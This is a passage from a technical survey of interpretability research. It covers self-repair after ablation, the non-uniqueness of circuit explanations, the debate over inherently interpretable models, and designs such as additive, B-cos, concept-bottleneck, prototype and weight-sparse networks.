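*The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early study of self-repair. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention or feed-forward output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts. They then measured how every later layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer changed.

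In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though damage can spread to later layers. In the examples studied, a later attention layer increased its contribution when an earlier one was ablated. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduced the logit of the preferred answer, also reduced it by less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect predicted this compensation best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

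An earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components anyway, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

Ablating a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads in several families of models, using general text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct answer's logit rose after ablation.

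Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. If the new divisor is S′, and no other component changes, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, after capping extreme values, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

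Rushing and Nanda also found a few feed-forward neurons that normally subtract from the answer and subtract less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most active of these repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts, and they concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Backups or counterweights

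Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components which appear to compensate for a removed signal are counterweights that already oppose it in the intact model. To test this, they varied the signal's strength instead of deleting it. The models tested were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They judged statements true or false, and the statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

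They set these neurons to a "dose" λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have their values for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. For each later unit, the researchers measured its contribution E to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative slope (γ) means that a unit's contribution rises as the signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. One Gemma neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal weakened and reversed.

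A straight line is evidence against a unit that stays idle until the signal falls below some threshold, but it doesn't rule out every kind of backup. In the example of the maximum, the later component contributes ReLU(1 − a), which also rises in a straight line as a falls from 1 to 0. Some units, including the Gemma neuron, opposed the verdict before any intervention, which is stronger evidence for counterweights. Others were inert before it, and an inert unit that becomes helpful looks just like a backup. The researchers selected units for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply to other units or tasks.

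Components also oppose each other in models that haven't been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers partly reversed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart generally didn't. Amplifying one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which indicates that the second responds to the first.

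The reversal was selective, cancelling some directions almost completely and reinforcing others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this directly. Even if they are wrong, a layer's direct effect can include material that the next layer then removes. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so findings about opposition in that much-studied model may not carry over to newer ones.

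### Repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models repaired themselves less on one task. If they had repaired themselves more, ablation would have become less informative as models grew. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the score was how far the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John". Certain heads copy the right name, and later "copy-suppression" heads reduce its logit.

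After the copying heads are ablated, the repair can be divided into three parts: weaker suppression, changes in all other components, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, these contributed 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 logits respectively, or 0.97 in total. Six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, were then compared at a point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits.

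| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repaired | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the output | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model, as a share of the logit difference | 25% | 5% |

The smallest model overcompensated, while the largest repaired only about a quarter of the loss. The largest model had less suppression to release, and its other heads also responded less. The same thing happened in OPT, a second family of models. However, this evidence comes from one task in fairly old models, and in the GPT-2 results for induction heads, compensation was strongest in the larger versions. The two results may not conflict, because GPT-2 Large is smaller than all but one of these Pythia models. Neither result shows how much self-repair to expect in the largest current models.

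### From ablations to circuits

Researchers often use ablation to find a circuit. One automated method, ACDC, goes through a network's connections and removes each one whose loss hardly affects the output. This requires a run for every connection, so faster methods estimate all the effects from gradients. Rushing and Nanda think partial self-repair does limited harm here, because the goal is only to find out whether a component matters. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after losing half their apparent effect. But the search can misclassify borderline components, as well as any component whose loss the network fully repairs.

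A proposed circuit then needs testing as a whole. The usual test is to keep the circuit, remove or replace everything outside it, and check whether the output stays the same. A complementary test is to remove the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears.

These tests can give different answers for y = max(a, b). If a and b are equal on every test input, a circuit containing only a reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only b. Each passes the first test but fails the second, because the output stays the same when either one is removed. Only the circuit containing both a and b passes both tests.

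### Eighty-five circuits for one function

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests of circuits identify a single explanation for a single trained model. The Rashomon effect instead concerns several models that perform equally well.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data.

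They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. For instance, a neuron that computes a + b has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The interpretations of different neurons must be consistent with each other, which rules out many combinations. Even so, each perfect circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

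A second approach is to choose an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that a or b is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether a is true without b, or b without a. A mapping assigns each intermediate result, such as "a or b", to a set of neurons. To test it, an experimenter replaces those neurons' values with values from a run on another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms by hand and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

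As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

These totals exaggerate the variety somewhat, because two circuits count as rivals even if they differ by only one connection. But the two XOR algorithms are clearly different accounts of how the network works, and both passed perfectly.

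What happens in large models is less clear, because nobody can list all their circuits. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model performs many tasks, so there is some reason to hope that it has fewer explanations too. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

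### Mappings that can match anything

The XOR experiments used fairly simple mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed arbitrarily complicated ones and proved that, under mild conditions, some mapping will align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy, including on the task with Mary and John.

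A mapping used to interpret a layer can itself compute the function credited to that layer. Suppose the first layer computes s = x₁ + 2x₂ for inputs of 0 or 1, and later layers output 1 if s is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. The first layer only forms a weighted sum, and the later layers compute XOR from it. But a mapping that labels 1 and 2 "true", and 0 and 3 "false", applies the same rule as the later layers. It therefore passes every interchange test for the claim that the first layer computes XOR, because inserting a "true" value always makes the output 1 and inserting a "false" value always makes it 0.

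The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, a property that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the final state of many language models. If a state identifies the input, a flexible enough mapping can in principle recover the input and compute whatever the algorithm requires. Testing the mapping on new inputs doesn't necessarily reveal that the mapping is doing the computation, since the learned mappings in the paper also worked on unseen data.

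### Narrowing down the explanations

The most direct remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the last example, a linear mapping could only split the values of s at a single cut-off, and no cut-off separates 1 and 2 from both 0 and 3, so the restriction rules out the false claim about the first layer. But it could also rule out true claims if a network stores something in a nonlinear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that do, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. The restriction also doesn't help choose among the 85 XOR circuits, because Méloux and colleagues identified those by their outputs, without any mapping.

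Another option is to require an explanation to correctly predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it. Ahmad and colleagues did this when they tested their lines at new doses. The rival explanations must predict different results for these interventions. For max(a, b), "the output comes from a" and "either a or b is enough" agree on all ordinary inputs where a equals b, but they predict different outputs when a is removed. By contrast, more interchange tests of the same kind can't distinguish between mappings that already pass all of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules that require an explanation to account for every part of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

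Preferring the simplest explanation does not always single one out, because several explanations in their experiments could be equally simple. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

Shared benchmarks would address a different weakness: researchers rarely know which circuit a network uses, so they can't check a method's answer. If someone builds a network with a known circuit, everyone can test whether their method finds it. Researchers tested cross-layer transcoders this way on a toy model and found circuits that reproduced the outputs but skipped real steps. Untrained networks are another useful control, because a method that finds a sophisticated algorithm in random weights isn't detecting anything the network learned. These tests can show that a method fails, but passing them is weaker evidence that it works on language models,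 whose circuits may be very different from those that researchers build.

Finally, one can accept that several explanations are valid and ask only whether each is good enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it lets someone predict or control the model.

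Whether a circuit containing only a is enough depends on the purpose. It predicts max(a, b) when a and b are always equal, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour also needs to know about b, because switching off a would leave the behaviour intact.

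## The argument for inherently interpretable models, and the early designs

People who can't decide between rival explanations of a model could train an inherently interpretable model instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that they should do so for decisions such as whether to release a prisoner or how to treat a patient. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, that high-stakes decisions need an explanation that does, and that an interpretable model can usually be just as accurate.

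### Whether an explanation can match the model

Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the original. She argues that if the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. So if the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the two models agree for 90% of people, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%.

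Two models can agree about a particular person and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model could use race to compensate for a curve it can't fit.

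This premise is strong against imitations of a model but weaker against attributions, which answer narrower questions. Single removal gives the exact effect of masking one word, and OpenBox gives the exact linear classifier that a network applies within one region, but neither makes the original model unnecessary. The risk is that someone treats the answer to one question as the answer to another, as in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

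Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that every explanation loses information and so must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, but they draw a different conclusion than Rudin does. Because almost any method has a counterexample, they consider it unproductive to keep finding new ones. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs and decide whether that is good enough.

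### What high-stakes decisions need

Rudin gives practical reasons for demanding more. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the score omits. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know this. The score also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of entries contain independent typing errors, 73% of people have at least one error in their data.

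These problems come from secrecy as much as from complexity. Rudin notes that COMPAS, according to its documentation, would be an interpretable model if the company published it. The example therefore supports her case against proprietary models better than her case against deep networks.

Rudin also describes a deep network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of machine. She grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A saliency map that highlights a printed word can reveal a fault even if the map is wrong about some images. Justifying a decision to the person it affects is harder, because the explanation has to be right in that person's case.

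Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe a similar division of labour in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. For critical applications, one could prefer models designed for explanation. One could use post-hoc methods where someone can check the result independently, such as in drug discovery, where an attribution may suggest which part of a genome matters and a laboratory experiment can test the suggestion.

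Lipton, however, warns that if doctors will trust only a transparent model, and that model is less accurate, building trust now could conflict with improving health care in the long run. This objection matters only if transparency does reduce accuracy.

### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. She also reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition.

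Her most striking example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

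(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of if-then rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models, based on the Rashomon effect. If the set of almost equally accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This abundance of models made feature rankings unstable for Caraker and colleagues, but here it helps by giving people more models to choose from.

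The argument makes a simple and accurate model plausible but doesn't guarantee one, since a large set of good models could all be complicated. Rudin presents it as a theory that would explain the pattern if true. The argument also requires a definition of "simple" for each field. Rudin says a rule that uses only a few pixels makes no sense for images.

Lipton adds that linear models often match deep networks only after heavy feature engineering. The complexity has then moved from the model into its input features. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard. Madsen and colleagues (2024) also note that insurers and lenders often lack the expertise to build such models, so they use standard black boxes and explain them afterwards.

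Whether an interpretable model is less accurate has to be checked for each application. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Interpretability as a claim to test

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each input and parameter may have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure may have known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. Linear models have a clear advantage only in the third sense, because a large one can take too long to work through and heavily engineered inputs can lack intuitive meaning. A compact neural network can be easier to work through than a long list of rules.

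Rudin can accept most of this. She values models with few terms and meaningful features, and she denies that one definition suits every field. But it follows that a model isn't interpretable just because it belongs to a family such as linear models or decision trees, so someone has to examine each model.

Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified", using the same tests as for post-hoc methods. They also say the tests shouldn't rely on people's opinions of the explanations, because those opinions measure how convincing an explanation is. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the system and would perform better with it, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with its reasoning.

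### The Guide Labs version of the argument

In 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs restated the case for interpretable models as a claim about training. The standard objective rewards a model only for accurate predictions, not for dividing its internal values into meaningful units or responding sensibly to a missing input. Post-hoc methods assume that such structure exists and try to recover it. The researchers therefore blame the failures of these methods on how the models are trained, rather than on flaws in each method.

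Standard training therefore does not guarantee valid attributions, but it may still produce useful structure. The shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly without being trained to. Some autoencoder latents in GPT-2 also recur from run to run and matter for its predictions.

To provide a guarantee, the company sets five conditions for an inherently interpretable model. Two of them are its conditions for faithfulness: agreement (the scores predict what interventions do) and validity (training prepared the model for those interventions). The other three are:

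- Nativeness: the variables that receive scores take part in computing the output. A separate classifier that detects a topic in a model's hidden states fails this condition, because the model never uses the classifier's answer.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable correctly describes what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the scored variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the model reports the remainder separately.

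Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. Suppose a model's logit of 5 consists of 2 from a variable called "weather", 1 from one called "travel" and a remainder of 2, so the named variables cover 60% of the logit. If the "weather" variable also responds to sailing, its score can still predict exactly the effect of changing it, but the name is misleading. If the remainder is 4.9, the parts still add up to exactly 5, but the named variables explain almost none of it.

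Guide Labs promises less than Rudin demands. Its definition covers particular questions and interventions, and the company says its approach doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable. It also argues that the approach reduces the Rashomon problem, because every model trained this way uses the same list of concepts and represents a concept's absence in the same way. However, two training runs could still give the concept "weather" different scores for the same sentence.

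Earlier designs each satisfy some of these conditions by restricting how information can reach the output.

### Additive networks

The strictest restriction is to keep the inputs apart until the final sum. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each feature its own small neural network and added the results:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a constant and E[y] is the predicted average of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability and g converts it into log-odds. Each fᵢ takes only one feature as input, so it can be as deep and nonlinear as necessary, and a person can still plot it against xᵢ and read the feature's contribution from the curve. The researchers shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so the score is relative to the average person or house in the data.

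The curves describe the model's calculation exactly. No two features interact in the sum, so single removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the same contribution for each feature, but they can differ on its contribution to the probability. If two features each add 1 to log-odds of 0, whichever is added first raises the probability from 50% to 73%, and the other raises it from 73% to 88%.

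Agarwal and colleagues compared additive networks with other models on four datasets. Higher scores are better for deaths in intensive care and credit card fraud. The figures for house prices and credit scores are errors, so lower is better.

| | Intensive care | Fraud | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Additive network | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
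| Ordinary deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

Additive networks performed about as well as deep networks on the first two tasks. Their error was 14% higher for house prices and 5% higher for credit scores. The higher error for house prices is unsurprising, because location depends on longitude and latitude together. The longitude curve rises sharply around San Francisco and Los Angeles, but an additive model has to apply the same rise to every place at that longitude, regardless of latitude.

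No amount of training can remove this limit. For any additive function of two inputs,

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0)

An additive network sums a separate function of each input, so with two binary inputs it must satisfy f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). Exclusive or gives 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so an additive network can't compute it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies the same weakness and describes a hypothetical decision tree that could use more complicated functions at each split but would be penalized for them. Agarwal and colleagues claim that additive networks lose only a little accuracy on tabular data. Photographs would be much harder, because the meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it.

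An exact description of the model can also be an inaccurate description of the world. On the intensive care data, networks with two different kinds of neuron predicted almost equally well but learned visibly different curves, one smoother than the other. The researchers therefore plot the curves from many trained models together, along with the amount of data at each point, to show where the curves differ.

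### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, took nearly the opposite approach for images. Their networks let inputs mix freely but restrict the form of each step, so that the whole calculation reduces to one weighted sum for each image. In place of an ordinary weighted sum, a B-cos unit computes

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, it responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. This makes the unit nonlinear, so the network doesn't need a separate activation function.

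For a given image, the cosine factors are just numbers that rescale the weights. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices combine into one:

f(x) = W(x)x

Pixel i contributes W(x)ᵢxᵢ to the output for a class. The contributions add up to the whole output because the layers, unlike those of an ordinary ReLU network, have no biases.

A ReLU network without biases would also have exact sums of this kind, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that the ReLU network's effective weights wouldn't generally have the same meaning. A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that maximum only when the weights align with the input. Training favours large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify that class. The effective weights that Böhle and colleagues display as pictures often show a recognisable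 object.

The network also represents colour differently. Each pixel has six values: red, green and blue, and 1 minus each of these. A black pixel is therefore (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can receive a score, which it cannot under the usual encoding.

The reported loss of accuracy is small. The 2022 paper found similar performance on ImageNet after converting several common networks. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) later added normalisation and attention layers. Its best models classified more than 80% of ImageNet images correctly on the first guess, which the paper describes as similar to conventional networks. However, the original design used more weights, because it replaced each neuron with two B-cos units and passed on the larger result.

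The exact sum doesn't give the effect of changing the input, because W(x) changes too. Take a single unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (4, 3). The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is about 4.6. With a zero baseline, four rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
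| Shapley value | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Single removal | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

B-cos assigns equal contributions to the two inputs, but removing x₂ lowers the output by 3.2, more than removing x₁ does. Under each of the first three rules, the contributions add up exactly to the output, but they differ from rule to rule. In Guide Labs' terms, B-cos contributions have nativeness and full coverage, but the design does not ensure agreement.

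The linear summary of a B-cos transformer also holds the attention weights fixed. Like some relevance propagation rules, it therefore assigns no contribution to a part of the image that affects the output only by changing those weights.

### Concept bottlenecks

Additive and B-cos networks give scores to raw inputs, which may mean little to a person. Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020 to give scores to named concepts instead. Madsen and colleagues describe it as two functions in sequence:

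c = φ(x) and y = ψ(c)

The first function, φ, is an ordinary deep network that converts an image into a list of concept values, such as "striped wings" or "long beak". The second is usually linear and predicts the label from those values alone. Inputs can mix in any way inside φ, but they can affect the label only through the named concepts. If the final layer gives concept j the weight wⱼ, the concept's score is wⱼcⱼ, which correctly predicts how editing the concept changes the output. This holds only if the edited value stays within the range the model was trained on.

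Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. One loss rewards correct concept values and another rewards correct predictions.

The loss in accuracy depends on what the list of concepts leaves out. Suppose two bird species share every listed attribute and each makes up 5% of the photographs. A model that reports every concept correctly can only guess between them, so it can't be more than 95% accurate overall. Adding concepts can reduce this loss, but someone has to think of them and label them. Guide Labs reports that its language model Steerling-8B, which has a related layer, scores within about 10% of comparable models trained with more compute.

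A network can avoid the 95% limit in a way that damages the explanation. Both species have striped wings, so the correct value is 1 for each. Suppose φ instead gives 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second. The concept loss penalises these small errors only slightly, and the final layer can use them:

score for the first species = 10c − 9

The score is +0.5 for the first species and −0.5 for the second, so the model now distinguishes them perfectly. The explanation attributes the prediction to "striped wings", but the wings are equally striped and the variable encodes some other difference between the birds. This is called concept leakage, and Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes a person's gender.

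Leakage breaks interpretation but leaves nativeness, agreement and validity intact, because editing the variable still has the predicted effect. A test that only edits concepts and checks the output therefore won't detect it. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would stop the leakage in the bird example, but it would also bring back the 95% limit.

A later design, the concept bottleneck generative model, adds unlabelled variables for whatever the named concepts omit. A further loss encourages these variables to carry different information from the concepts, so they can hold information that would otherwise leak into the concepts. But the model's predictions may depend mostly on the unlabelled variables. The named concepts are then accurately labelled but hardly affect the predictions, so the model fails the coverage condition.

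### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a classification by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. Rudin describes a version that she developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others, called "This looks like that". They add a prototype layer to the end of an image network. During training, the layer selects typical parts of each class, such as the head or the feathers of a blue jay. For a new image, the network measures how closely any part resembles each prototype, and the score for a class is a weighted sum:

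class score = Σₖ wₖ · (similarity to prototype k)

In one of her examples, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, its throat, its feathers, and its abdomen and leg to four prototypes. The network computes the score only from these similarities, so their contributions to it are exact.

Rudin says that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but are harder to train than ordinary networks. She helped develop prototype networks, and her paper gives no figures for the accuracy comparison, so any loss of accuracy is less certain than for additive networks, for which a table of results is available.

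The design restricts only the end of the network. Madsen and colleagues (2024) list prototype networks among the models in which only part is constrained and the rest can mix inputs like any black box.

A prototype network compares internal values that earlier layers have already mixed. Suppose the value at the throat's position is 0.56a + 0.44b, where a comes from the throat and b from the background, and the prototype has the value 1. A bird with a = 1 and b = 1 matches the prototype perfectly. The same throat against a background with b = 0 gives 0.56. The display would mark the throat in both cases, although the background caused the entire difference between the two values.

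Even without mixing, a similarity score doesn't show what makes two parts similar. Two throats may match in colour, texture or shape, and the network doesn't label which of these it used. A person looking at the pair will probably supply a reason, which may be wrong.

An experimenter could test for mixing by changing the background while leaving the marked part alone, and checking whether the similarity stays the same. Designers could also make the earlier layers easier to trace. *COMIX* (2025) combines prototypes with B-cos networks, whose layers reduce to a single linear operation for each image. In principle, each match can then be written as an exact sum of contributions from the pixels, although the sum wouldn't predict the effect of changing those pixels.

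## Interpretable language models: sparse weights and concept layers

Most of the early designs sort images or table rows into a few classes. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, drawing on everything from grammar to medicine. Two recent projects train language models to be interpretable from the start. Researchers at OpenAI removed nearly all the connections inside a transformer, so that each neuron combines only a few values. The company Guide Labs kept the transformer's layers dense and added a layer after them that represents the final state as a sum of concepts.

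### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then steadily reduced the number over roughly the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next step still updates it and may make it large enough to keep. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

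Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so a model with few connections tends to keep each concept in one place. Sparse connections limit mixing within each step but not across the whole network. If every value draws on four values from the step before, then after eight steps it can draw on earlier values through 4⁸ = 65,536 routes. A typical model in the paper has a residual stream of only 2,048 numbers, so a late neuron can still depend on most of the input. A person can follow each step more easily, because each neuron has a handful of incoming weights to examine instead of thousands. The neurons are nonlinear, so different attribution rules can still assign different importance to the same inputs.

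### Pruning a model down to one circuit

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single numbers inside an attention head, and the points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

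For each task, a mask determines which nodes to keep. Every other node is frozen at its average value over the training text. The procedure learns the mask by gradient descent, minimising

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

A keep-or-drop switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means the right token's typical probability is e^(−0.15), or 86%.

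At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, which would not happen if the circuit left out a working backup.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

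1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive signal favours a double mark as the next token, and a negative one favours a single mark.

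This circuit explains why the head attends where it does, which the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* leave out. But its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them, so the circuit doesn't show everything these components do. Only some of its nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

A second circuit allowed Gao and colleagues to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers predicted that long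 nested lists would fool the complete model, and they did. Such lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the size of a circuit, because the prediction concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

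### Whether the model uses the circuits

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse models on simple stories and repeated the pruning on three tasks. For two of the tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. For the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

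Drori then gave the pruning procedure a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to produce "is" instead of "he" after a male name and "when" instead of "she" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Nothing in ordinary stories would teach a model the nonsense rule, so pruning had probably assembled the circuit from parts the model normally uses for other tasks.

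Another experiment used sentences like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person. Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched. They had the small size and low loss that the procedure selects for, but they followed a rule that the model doesn't use.

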